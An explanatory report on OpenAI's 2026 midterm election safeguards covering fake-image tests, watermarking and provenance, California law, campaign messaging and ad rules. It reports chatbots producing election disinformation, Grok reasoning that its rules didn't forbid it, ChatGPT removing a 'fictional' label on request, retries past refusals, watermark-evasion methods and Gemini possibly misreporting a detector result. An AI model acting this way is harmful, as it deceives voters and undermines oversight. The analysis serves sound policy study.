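The researchers then tried to produce fake evidence for the same conspiracy theories. Most chatbots refused to write a large set of requests for such material, but xAI's Grok wrote one, and at one point noted that its rules didn't list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. Every tool the researchers then used to make the fakes produced some convincing ones. These included a picture of someone pushing a pile of mail ballots into a drop box, an invented raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible. The tools sometimes added unrequested details that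 made the fakes more persuasive, such as government seals.

Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes an Atlantic article that is probably about the same tests. In those tests, several chatbots also made a realistic photo of a man holding a foreign passport.

ChatGPT occasionally made realistic fakes in this round, depending on which mode the researchers used. The slower mode, which works through a request before responding, produced a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, and refused to remove the label. The fast mode removed it on request. Anyone can switch modes, so a safeguard that applies in only one of them is of little use.

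The study also found that Runway, a video and image tool, drew a scene of someone tampering with mail but quietly replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. Google's Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers asked. Ahmed concludes that outright refusal may sometimes be the best response.

**Recognition.** The researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had made themselves, and some linked the fakes to real events or credited them to real photographers. Norden said Gemini improved after 2 August, when a California law on labelling AI images took effect. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that most of the others still weren't looking for the labels in October.

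### The October rerun

The Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported that ChatGPT was the only one of the six generators that had become safer. Gemini and Meta AI made fake election images more readily than before. The remaining three changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

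| Tool | First round | October |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, election fraud scenes | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Consistently drew cartoons |
| ChatGPT fast mode, fake federal memo | Removed the "fictional" label on request | Drew a cartoon of the memo |
| ChatGPT slow mode, fake federal memo | Offered only a labelled version | Refused |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Made more realistic images with no visible watermark, though an invisible one remained |
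| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

Ahmed says the gap between ChatGPT's two modes has closed. The two modes still respond differently to the memo, but neither produces a version that could pass as real.

The rerun probably took place before OpenAI announced the rule, because the Brennan Center published the results only two days after the announcement. If so, ChatGPT was drawing these cartoons before 20 October.

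This is good evidence that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour, but it may overstate how well the rule works on new requests, because the researchers reused their earlier ones. They had published the study in August, with many of the resulting images, and had contacted the major AI companies that day. OpenAI could have fixed those particular cases without fixing similar ones. There is no evidence that it did this deliberately, but a fair test of the rule would use requests the company hasn't seen.

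Two journalists got different results when they asked ChatGPT for realistic election images. CNET's reporter got a cartoon and asked for a realistic version, which ChatGPT refused to make. Pearl, writing for Gizmodo, also got a cartoon, of a different scene, and ChatGPT made the realistic version when asked. It looked somewhat staged, but Pearl found it plausible enough to add a watermark before publishing it at high resolution.

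Two attempts can't establish a failure rate, but they suggest that failures aren't very rare. If ChatGPT refused 95% of the time, there would be only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure in two tries. Even if it failed only one time in ten, a user who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one realistic image, assuming each attempt were independent. OpenAI can counter this by watching for repeated attempts, but the more direct fix is to apply the rule to the whole conversation, so that a follow-up request gets the same treatment as the first.

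Pearl also sent the request to Gemini, which refused outright. The refusal is consistent with the Brennan Center's finding that Gemini had become more permissive, because a generator can refuse one scene and make another. Ranking the tools by a single request would therefore be unreliable.

### Borderline requests

OpenAI hasn't explained how ChatGPT should handle harder cases, so the following is an interpretation of the rule's wording, not a record of what ChatGPT does.

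A voting group might want a picture of a long queue at a polling place to encourage people to vote early. Someone else could post the same picture on election day with a caption claiming a four-hour wait. ChatGPT can't predict which caption the image will get, and any long queue "may discourage voting" if the rule is read literally. A cartoon seems a reasonable default, since it would serve the voting group almost as well and real photographs of queues are easy to find. But the rule would go too far if it turned every picture of people waiting to vote into a cartoon.

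A teacher might ask for a historical scene of officials turning Black citizens away from a registration office in Mississippi in the early 1960s. The rule would apply because the scene depicts election interference, even though the events are real. A cartoon could look disrespectful, while a realistic picture could later circulate as a genuine archive photo. A sober drawing or painting would avoid both problems. OpenAI uses "stylized" and "cartoonified" to mean the same thing, so it isn't clear whether the user can choose a style other than a cartoon.

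The rule works best when a news site wants a picture for an article on something like the illegal ballot collection in North Carolina in 2018. Readers are used to drawings beside news stories, and a realistic AI picture of a crime that nobody photographed would mislead them even in an honest article.

**A realistic portrait of a candidate.** A picture of the invented candidate Reyes speaking at a lectern shows no election interference and wouldn't discourage anyone from voting, so the stylization rule doesn't apply. Whether ChatGPT will make it depends on how OpenAI treats images of real people.

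### Images of real politicians

OpenAI's 2026 election plan contains no separate rule on portraits of politicians. In January 2024, OpenAI promised that its image generator would decline requests for pictures of real people, "including candidates", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*. ChatGPT turned down more than 250,000 requests under that policy, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT rejected 250,000 election deepfake requests* (2024).

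OpenAI dropped the general refusal in March 2025, when it put a new image generator into ChatGPT. It said in its safety document for that launch that it would not block images of adult public figures, who could opt out. Its October 2025 usage policies prohibit using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about whether it is authentic. The election plan also bans mass-produced campaign images for or against a candidate.

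Together these suggest that ChatGPT may make a realistic portrait of a politician who hasn't opted out, but users are not allowed to pass it off as genuine or use it in mass campaign material. This is the best available reading because OpenAI did not restate its rule on public figures for the 2026 elections.

The change has partly reversed an older weakness. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a nonprofit that studies online harm, found that the image generators it tested produced fake voting scenes when prompted more often overall than fake pictures of candidates. OpenAI now has a specific safeguard for voting scenes, while its protection for candidates depends more on how people use the image.

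That leaves a gap for realistic pictures of invented events, such as Holt collapsing at a rally or taking an envelope of cash. These show neither election interference nor anything that would obviously keep people from voting, but one could lose Holt votes if it spread the weekend before the election. OpenAI's policies forbid using such a picture to deceive, but unless ChatGPT detects the danger and refuses the request, they apply only after the picture exists. OpenAI could close much of the gap by also stylizing pictures of invented events involving real candidates, while still allowing ordinary portraits.

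## Marking and checking AI-generated images

If ChatGPT does make a realistic picture of the invented candidate Holt taking an envelope of cash, OpenAI's remaining technical safeguard is to make the picture traceable. ChatGPT's images carry two hidden marks, and anyone can check for them on a public web page. People need this check because they struggle to recognize AI-generated images themselves. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults do little better than guessing on images from models released since 2025.

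The marks show an image's provenance, meaning where it came from and how someone made or changed it. They don't show whether the image is misleading. A cartoon of ballot stuffing, which ChatGPT now draws in place of a realistic scene, carries the marks but will rarely fool anyone. A genuine photograph of a long queue in 2020 carries no AI mark, but it is badly misleading with the caption "Milwaukee, right now". OpenAI warns on its help page that a match doesn't confirm that an image is accurate, unedited or in the right context.

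### The signed record: C2PA

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that publishes a standard for recording where media came from. OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to its images in 2024. Camera makers and news organisations use the same standard for real photographs, so an image with a C2PA record isn't necessarily AI-generated, and a viewer has to read the record to check.

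The process has four steps:

1. When ChatGPT finishes an image, its software writes a record of the image's origin, including the tool that made it and a statement that it is AI-generated.
2. The software calculates a hash of the image, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel, and adds it to the record.
3. OpenAI signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only OpenAI can produce it.
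4. A checking program later recalculates the hash and tests the signature. A different hash means that someone changed the image after OpenAI signed the record. A failed signature means that someone changed the record or that OpenAI never signed it.

An editing program that supports C2PA can add its own signed entry, so the file keeps a history of its changes.

The record is very hard to forge but easy to lose. It is stored in the image file, and platforms often discard such data when they compress an upload. A screenshot lacks the record because it is a new file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also lists resizing and changes of file format as causes of loss. Removing the record leaves no trace that it existed. TechInformed describes a partial remedy, in which a company stores a copy of the record elsewhere and uses a watermark or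 a fingerprint of the image to find it.

### The hidden signal: SynthID

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second mark, a watermark called SynthID that Google DeepMind developed. It is in the image's pixels, so it doesn't depend on the file's metadata. OpenAI applies it to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API for developers.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of two neural networks. An encoder changes the pixels of a finished image by amounts too small for people to notice, and a decoder scores how strongly an image shows the resulting pattern. During training, software damages images between the encoder and the decoder, for example by cropping, compressing or rotating them. Training adjusts both networks until the decoder can still separate marked images from unmarked ones, while limiting how visibly the encoder changes an image.

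This is why the watermark can survive a screenshot. The screenshot loses the metadata but copies the pixels that contain the watermark's pattern, and any resizing or compression resembles the damage applied to images during training.

To decide whether an image is marked, Gowal and colleagues compare its score with the scores of a large set of images known to be unmarked. If only one in 1,000 of those images scores as high, the detector can treat the image as marked, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. They make a similar comparison with images known to carry the mark. If the two comparisons don't give a clear answer, the detector can leave the image unclassified.

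SynthID can also carry a short message, 136 bits long in the version Google offers to partners, that can distinguish one company's images from another's. OpenAI's checking page looks specifically for SynthID watermarks from OpenAI, so it presumably relies on a message like this.

A stronger watermark pattern survives more damage but becomes visible, and a longer message is harder to recover. Logos, black-and-white photographs and sparse drawings are especially difficult to mark because they have few places to hide a pattern. Some of ChatGPT's election cartoons are probably in this group, though marking them matters least. Lowering the detection threshold would catch more damaged images but also flag more genuine photographs. In an election, a false alarm may be a worse mistake than a missed image, since a politician could cite it to dismiss a real picture of misconduct.

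### How well the watermark holds up

In published tests, the mark held up well under ordinary edits. Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs with 30 common changes, such as crops, filters, noise and added text. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, the detector found 99.98% of the marked images, compared with 90.62% for the best rival system. When each edit was applied at its harshest strength, it found 99.72%. In the most difficult test, which combined several edits at full strength, it found 98.06%, while no rival passed 56%.

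However, Google ran this test on its own product, and OpenAI's announcement gives no detection or false alarm rate for OpenAI's images. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean wrongly flagging about 1,000 of every million unmarked pictures, which matters if a platform scans everything people upload.

The figures don't cover deliberate attempts to defeat the watermark. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reports that internet users have built tools that they say remove SynthID. EBU also saw Google's detector miss a photograph of a screen showing an AI image, a workaround that takes no technical skill. Attackers may also add a watermark to a genuine photograph to make it look fake. Gowal and colleagues suggest requiring both the watermark and a match with a stored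 fingerprint of the original AI image, but that means keeping a database of generated images.

The watermark should therefore work well on a picture that people pass around casually, and much less reliably against an organised campaign.

### What the verification tool's answers mean

In May, OpenAI launched a preview of a page that checks an uploaded picture for both marks and gives one of four results. The explanations below are based on OpenAI's guidance and on what the two marks can survive.

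| Marks found | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| C2PA and SynthID | OpenAI's tools made the image, and the file has kept its record |
| SynthID only | OpenAI's tools made the image, but a screenshot or a platform removed the record |
| C2PA only | OpenAI's tools made the image, probably before the company adopted SynthID in May 2026 |
| Neither | No conclusion about whether AI made the image |

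OpenAI treats either mark as enough to confirm that an image came from its tools, and says errors are rare. But a match doesn't show how much of the image is invented. If a photographer asks ChatGPT to brighten a real photo of a polling place, the result will presumably carry the same watermark as an entirely invented scene. The C2PA record might show the difference, if it is still attached to the file.

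People are most likely to misread the result "no mark found." The picture may be a real photograph, but it may equally come from another company's generator, or from ChatGPT before OpenAI introduced the marks. It may even be a recent ChatGPT image that lost its record and whose watermark became too weak to detect. OpenAI rightly draws no conclusion when the tool finds nothing.

### Working out the odds for an unmarked image

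In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 pictures of alleged election fraud circulate in the last week of a campaign. AI made 600 of them and 400 are genuine. OpenAI's tools made 240 of the AI pictures (40%), and the checking page recognises 95% of those 240 after people have cropped and reposted them.

The page finds marks on 228 pictures. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about one other picture, so a match is almost conclusive evidence of where a picture came from.

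That leaves about 772 pictures with a "no mark" answer, of which 372 came from AI. Before the check, any one of the 1,000 pictures had a 60% chance of being AI-generated. After a "no mark" answer, the chance is still 48%.

If p is the share of pictures that AI made, s is the share of those that carry OpenAI's marks and d is the share of marked pictures that the tool detects, the chance that an unmarked result is an AI image is p(1 − sd) / (1 − psd), ignoring false alarms. Changing s while keeping the other numbers the same gives these results:

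| AI pictures that carry OpenAI's marks | Pictures with no match | AI pictures among them | Chance that an unmatched picture is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 943 | 543 | 58% |
| 40% | 772 | 372 | 48% |
| 90% | 487 | 87 | 18% |

Improving the watermark would help far less than covering more generators. With OpenAI's share at 40%, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% only reduces the chance from 48% to 47%. OpenAI's real share is likely to be lower among deceptive pictures than among AI pictures in general, because someone planning to deceive can choose a generator that adds no marks.

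Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported in May that Kakao and ElevenLabs were also adding the SynthID watermark. But OpenAI's page doesn't recognise other companies' images, so a careful viewer has to try several detectors. OpenAI said in May that it hoped to support checks across companies in the following months. A single page that detected every company's marks would help voters more than further improving any one watermark.

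Another approach is a general detector, which looks for visual signs of AI and doesn't need a mark. It can check images from any generator, but it wrongly flags authentic images far more often. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five leading tools for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. On average, the tools labelled 13.33% of authentic images as AI-generated, and one tool labelled 40% that way. At the average rate, a detector would mislabel about 53 of the 400 genuine pictures in the example.

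### Text, audio and video

In its election plan, OpenAI promised marks only on images, but on 31 July it also added SynthID to supported audio from ChatGPT and its API, and the checking page began accepting audio files. This is useful for elections. *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of a state bill on AI labels by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the example of a fake recording that spread online days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a leading candidate seemed to boast about rigging the vote.

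Video is less well covered. OpenAI has added C2PA metadata and visible watermarks to videos from its generator, Sora, but the EBU reported in September that the checking page still didn't accept videos. Journalists were instead uploading screenshots from clips, which may give a clue to where the whole video came from.

Most AI-generated text is unmarked. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) reports that OpenAI had developed a text watermark but was still looking for alternatives. OpenAI worried that rewording the whole text could defeat the watermark and that using it would unfairly stigmatise non-native English speakers. On 5 October 2026, the company announced that it was extending its provenance work to text in the European Union to comply with the AI Act. It didn't announce the same for the US. There, a fake memo that ChatGPT generated as an image would carry a watermark,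 but the same words pasted into a document probably wouldn't.

### How social media platforms use the marks

Few people will upload a picture to a checking page before sharing it, so the marks help most when platforms read them and show a label. OpenAI says it is "happy to partner" with social media firms that want to use provenance when deciding which civic content to recommend, but it doesn't name a platform or a date.

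Platforms were reading the marks inconsistently a few months before the plan came out. In March, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on five platforms that had promised to label AI content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of these posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Most of these rates were higher than in an October 2025 audit.

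OpenAI's content did much better than the average. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had labelled all of it. The failures came largely from incompatible systems:

- LinkedIn read C2PA metadata but missed Meta's images, because Meta used a simpler label in the file's ordinary photo data.
- Instagram seemed to read that simpler label but not C2PA.
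- Pinterest read both, but couldn't interpret the more complex C2PA records that Google used.

According to Bernard, Meta promised in its election statement to rely on C2PA to identify AI content that users post. If Instagram still ignored C2PA in the autumn, Meta would have identified few pictures from ChatGPT this way.

After the audit, OpenAI adopted SynthID, a second mark that platforms can look for and that survives when someone reposts a screenshot. Since July, platforms have also been able to send images to OpenAI's checking service automatically. These changes help only if platforms use them.

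The sponsor of California's bill warned that visible labels can imply that every unlabelled picture is authentic. If a platform labels only half of its AI images, people who draw that conclusion will mistake the other half for authentic pictures.

### California's AI Transparency Act

Since 2 August 2026, marking images has also been a legal duty for OpenAI. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and later delayed its start by seven months. As it took effect, the Act required large providers to do the following, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026):

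- embed a hidden disclosure in every AI-generated image, video or audio file, with the name and version of the system, the date and a unique identifier
- give users the option of adding a visible label that is very hard to remove
- offer a free public tool that checks for the company's own content and accepts uploads, web links and automated requests

OpenAI opened its checking page to automated requests two days before the deadline, so the law probably influenced the timing. The Act doesn't require marks on text. State and local authorities can seek $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, but private individuals can't sue under the Act.

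The rules changed again within two months, when California enacted an amendment, SB 1000, on 30 September, effective immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the amendment removed a threshold that had limited the Act to systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. This closes an important gap, since a small generator can make a damaging fake as easily as a large one. The June version of the bill also dropped the visible label option and let companies send users to a suitable third-party tool instead of building their own.

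Compliance was poor at first. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies in August, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. These results are weaker than SynthID's laboratory results would suggest, although the companies use different marks. In a Reuters test that EBU cites, for example, Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after they were cropped.

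The biggest limitation for the midterms was timing. American voters saw more marked images than ever in November, but California doesn't require large platforms to detect provenance data and show it to users until 1 January 2027, two months after the election.

### Why chatbots still miss AI images

Many people who doubt a picture will ask a chatbot about it. Ahmed reported that in the Brennan Center's follow-up test, after the California law took effect, chatbots still failed to spot AI-generated images, and most didn't check for the required labels.

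A chatbot normally judges a picture by its content, and SynthID watermarks are designed not to change how the picture looks. The chatbot can find the watermark only if its developer connects it to the decoder, and it can read C2PA metadata only if the software passes on the file's data along with the picture. California requires companies to provide a detection tool, but a company can comply with a separate web page that its chatbot never uses.

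A chatbot can make this mistake even when the same company owns the image generator. In November 2025, NDTV carried an AFP report about a fabricated picture of Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges. Google's AI search mode identified the picture as authentic, but AFP's fact-checkers traced it to its creator and found that Google's AI had generated it.

A chatbot connected to a detector can still give unreliable answers. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini several times about the same White House image. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI tools in the image, but on the third test it answered that Google's AI hadn't made it. The detector may have been inconsistent, or Gemini may have misreported its result.

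A dedicated page like OpenAI's avoids the second problem because no language model interprets the score. OpenAI could avoid it in ChatGPT too by automatically running the check whenever someone uploads a picture and asks whether it is real, then displaying the result in fixed wording. When the check finds nothing, ChatGPT should give the page's cautious answer and suggest looking for the original source, instead of guessing from how the picture looks.

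## Campaign messaging and political advertising

OpenAI lets political campaigns use ChatGPT for office work but not to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate. In its May plan, OpenAI listed internal briefings, planning, everyday writing, translation, compliance and administrative tasks as examples of permitted work. The limit on messaging applies to anyone who uses OpenAI's tools to make messages for voters. A separate rule bars advertisers from showing political ads in ChatGPT.

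### What counts as scaled campaign messaging

OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* gives the fullest definition. The definition covers written, audio or visual messages, generated or distributed at scale, that advocate, even implicitly, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The rule applies to all users, including supporters with no connection to a campaign.

OpenAI's examples of banned uses include creating or automatically distributing:

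- campaign emails, texts, direct messages and robocalls
- social media posts and comments
- messages tailored to individuals or groups, even if a person reviews them before sending
- fake endorsements, testimonials and letters from voters

Users also can't use ChatGPT to decide which message a voter or donor should get, or use OpenAI's models to run a campaign chatbot that talks to the public.

OpenAI doesn't define "scaled". It could refer to the number of different messages, the number of recipients, or the use of software to produce and send messages automatically. The company tells campaigns to ask whether their workflow "creates or adapts scaled messaging content or automates distribution", which doesn't help much because the question uses the same undefined word. In 2023, volume seems to have been the main concern. Kim Malfacini, who helped write OpenAI's rules, told the New York Times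 that campaigns could use the tools and "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow", according to *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

The formal usage policy looks much stricter than the plan. In June, Bernard contrasted the plan's ban on scaled messaging with the policy's ban on "any use for" political campaigning. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November and still bans political campaigning without mentioning scale. Someone who read only that document could reasonably conclude that ChatGPT is not allowed to help with a campaign speech.

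The help page resolves most of this conflict by defining political campaigning as scaled messaging. OpenAI had published that definition by early June, and the current policy links the words "political campaigning," presumably to the same page. But the formal policy also bans lobbying, which the help page doesn't define. A group that wants 1,000 letters about a bill in Congress therefore can't assume its request is allowed just because no candidate or ballot measure is involved.

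In October, OpenAI added the words "including images and video" to its description of the ban. This was probably a clarification, since the help page already covered visual material.

### Five requests from a campaign

The table applies OpenAI's wording to five requests to help Reyes, the invented candidate for governor.

| Request | Does OpenAI allow it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A speech for Reyes to give | Yes | A person will deliver it |
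| One fundraising email for 100,000 people | Almost certainly not | Campaign emails are on the banned list, and the audience is large |
| 500 versions of a message for different voter groups | No | The list bans messages tailored to groups |
| A campaign leaflet translated into Spanish | Unclear | The plan allows translation, but the help page bans adapting mass messages |
| A volunteer's own social media post | Probably, if it is only one | Posts are on the banned list, but one post is hardly "scaled" |

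The speech is allowed even if a million people watch it on television. If the campaign later pastes the same words into a mass email, it has probably broken the rule, but ChatGPT has no information about that later use when it writes the speech.

The fundraising email probably counts as scaled even though it is a single text, because OpenAI names campaign emails specifically. A request for money to elect Reyes also at least implies support. If a staff member writes the email and asks ChatGPT to fix the grammar, that could count as either everyday writing or adapting a mass message. An email telling volunteers when to arrive on Saturday should be fine because it doesn't advocate for anyone.

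Translation is the hardest case. Translating voters' letters into English for Reyes's staff is internal work, but translating a leaflet for 20,000 Spanish-speaking households creates new mass campaign material. The help page doesn't include translation in its examples of permitted work. A leaflet that only lists polling hours falls outside the definition in any language.

A volunteer's request for one post explaining why she supports Reyes is close to the ordinary political discussion that OpenAI wants to allow. If she asks for 40 posts and has software publish them over a month, she breaks the rule. OpenAI doesn't specify how many she could post by hand. It could remove much of this uncertainty by adding these cases to its help page and saying whether each is allowed.

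### What campaign spending shows

For an early September 2026 investigation into campaigns' use of ChatGPT, The Washington Post searched campaign finance disclosures. It found that 39 candidates for Congress had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, and that around 30 parties and political action committees had reported payments to OpenAI. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes the Post's findings.

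Paying for ChatGPT doesn't break OpenAI's rules, and a campaign could use its subscription only for budgets and briefing notes. The amount spent doesn't reveal much either, because one cheap subscription can produce thousands of messages. Only two candidates reported using their subscription for advertising, which is much better evidence of a violation but not proof, since OpenAI allows campaigns to brainstorm slogans. One other candidate reported using AI to draft and personalise messages or create synthetic media, but didn't name the software.

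The disclosures therefore don't show 39 violations. They probably also miss many campaigns that use ChatGPT, because staff may use free accounts and consultants may pay for subscriptions themselves. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, told the Post that people mostly use AI to write emails, ad copy and scripts, but that nobody is going to announce it. Using OpenAI's tools to write the emails and ad copy would generally break the rule, while using them to write a script for a person to read would not.

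Surveys confirm that AI use is common in campaign work, but they don't measure violations. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2026) surveyed 213 members in March. The Post reports that 57% used AI daily, up from 34% a year earlier, mainly for internal tasks. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), daily use was 64% among Republican consultants and 49% among Democrats. These figures cover every AI tool, not just ChatGPT. The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, but lets them use Gemini for tasks such as coding and data analysis.

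### How ChatGPT applied the rule

The Post also tested ChatGPT in late July and early August by asking it to write fundraising texts, aimed at mothers, for a female veteran running for office. ChatGPT wrote several, but it refused the same request the week the investigation came out.

OpenAI may have tightened its safeguards in between, but the difference could also be due to chance. When the Post asked for a fundraising email for a particular candidate, ChatGPT sometimes wrote it and then refused the same prompt later that day. As with election images, a campaign that doesn't get what it wants the first time may succeed by asking again.

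ChatGPT refused to target mothers but offered to help with "general campaign fundraising language." OpenAI's written rule covers campaign emails and texts whether or not they target a particular group, so a staff member who followed ChatGPT's suggestion and sent the result to 100,000 people would probably still break the rule.

Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* describes a 2023 Washington Post investigation in which ChatGPT immediately answered requests such as one for a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump. In a more visible case before the 2024 election, OpenAI banned the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips* reports that this was the company's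 first known action over misuse in a campaign.

OpenAI's October update, about six weeks after the Post's 2026 investigation, repeated the ban. It didn't mention the Post's findings or announce action against any campaign.

### Arguments over the ban

OpenAI wants the limits to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. It also relies on the ban more than it once did. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop testing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. The company said it would instead address that risk by restricting campaign use in its terms of service and monitoring for violations.

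Campaign chatbots are the best argument for a ban. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* describes companies that train bots to text voters in a candidate's voice and record what each voter wants. One company, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, some lasting hours. A campaign could influence many people this way, since AI systems were better than professional canvassers at raising donations in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

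These conversations are also hard for anyone else to check, because each voter sees a different one. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) warns that chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. Nathan Rifkin, whose company does organising and fundraising for progressives, told NPR that people can lead a bot into saying "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice.

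The main argument against the ban is that small campaigns need the help most, because they can't hire writers and organisers as rich campaigns can. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running an uphill race for the House in West Virginia. Parsi is "personally pretty against AI" but used AI chatbots to text voters, hoping to make more of them feel heard.

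Lifting the ban might not close this gap, though. Sending texts and placing ads still costs money, so a rich campaign could make more use of 500 AI-written versions than a poor one. The argument is more convincing for drafting and translation, where poor campaigns are short of staff time.

Wilson objects that the rules can seem arbitrary. For example, a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education, but not to write a social media post promoting that policy. The fact that the post reaches voters doesn't explain the difference, because speeches reach voters too, and OpenAI allows ChatGPT to draft them.

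Enforcement is difficult because a request to ChatGPT doesn't show who will receive the text. A campaign staffer can ask for "a letter to a friend" and send it to 100,000 people, or request 500 versions over several days from different accounts. Campaigns can also switch to another company's model, or run an open one on their own computers, where no AI company monitors them. Consultants told the Post they expected more campaigns to leave AI-generated ads to super PACs, outside groups that can raise unlimited money. The ban could therefore mainly restrict campaigns that try to follow it.

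OpenAI has a better chance of detecting automated use. A chatbot that holds thousands of conversations through OpenAI's models leaves a pattern in the company's records, and anyone who receives its messages can report it. Semafor reported in 2023 that OpenAI was developing software to flag requests for large volumes of text that seemed related to campaigns or lobbying.

A narrower ban would probably work better. Campaigns sent mass emails long before ChatGPT existed, and when everyone gets the same email, journalists and opponents can check its claims. OpenAI could let campaigns use ChatGPT to draft one message that a person reviews and sends under the campaign's name, while still banning chatbots, tailored messages, automatic distribution and fake supporters. This would help campaigns with few staff and let OpenAI focus on the more dangerous uses.

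### Political ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The test covered logged-in American adults using the free version or Go, the cheapest subscription. According to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI already barred ads near political topics. In May, it promised not to allow political ads "this cycle" and linked that promise to its ban on scaled campaign messaging.

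The ban includes issue ads, which promote a position on a policy without necessarily naming a candidate. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, bar ads for or against political actors, elections, public policy or contested social issues. The examples include taxes, climate policy and immigration enforcement. A company could advertise solar panels but could not ask people to oppose a cut in solar subsidies.

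The policy also bars ads that encourage voting, even if the ads don't support a candidate, and all ads from government bodies, including public service announcements. A county election office therefore couldn't pay to tell ChatGPT users that a polling place had moved. ChatGPT might provide that information through Democracy Works to someone who asked, but an ad could reach people who didn't know to ask. OpenAI already checks its advertisers' identities, so an exception for verified election offices seems practical.

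OpenAI's ad policies also bar ordinary ads from conversations involving political advocacy, persuasion, campaigning or mobilisation. A question about where to vote doesn't clearly fit any of these, so the policies leave open whether a grocery ad could appear below the answer. On a help page for users, OpenAI says more broadly that ads are not eligible to appear near politics.

The ad ban should be much easier to enforce than the messaging ban, because OpenAI reviews each ad and the page it links to before the ad can run. Automated systems do most of this work, and people review some of the harder cases. An October ad for Reyes's memoir would be a harder case because it might only be meant to sell a book but would also show voters a candidate's name and face just before an election.

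The details of OpenAI's ad rules may have been slightly different on election day. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported in August that the rules had changed four times since March. The ban on political ads was still in force after the midterms, but OpenAI describes such ads only as "currently disallowed", so it could start accepting them before the 2028 presidential election.

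## How OpenAI looks for election misuse and what it has found

None of the covert influence operations that OpenAI exposed between June and October 2026 mainly targeted the US midterms. The closest was an Iranian operation that wrote mainly about the war between the United States and Iran, but also about American politics.

### Interference, demobilization and covert influence

OpenAI's usage policies ban "foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities" in a single line that defines neither term. Election interference usually means an illegitimate attempt to disrupt voting or vote counting, or to change the result, such as forging a notice from an election office, threatening poll workers or attacking election computers. Demobilization means discouraging or misleading people so that they don't vote.

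OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines a covert influence operation as a deceptive attempt to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes while hiding the identity or intentions of the people behind it. The deception is about who is speaking and why, so an operation can consist entirely of true statements.

Whether a false claim about voting is a mistake or deliberate misuse depends on who posts it and why. For example, someone might post that voting has moved to Wednesday 4 November. If they misread a notice, it is an honest error. If they send the message to supporters of Holt, the invented candidate for governor, to keep them from voting on Tuesday, it is demobilization. If a team abroad posts it under invented American names, it is also part of a covert influence operation.

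With open persuasion, voters know who is trying to convince them. Under its own name, Reyes's campaign can ask Holt's supporters to switch sides, although OpenAI's limit on scaled campaign messaging still applies. An activist group that openly urges people to boycott an election is a harder case, because it deceives nobody but does discourage voting. OpenAI's one-line ban doesn't make clear whether ChatGPT may help such a group.

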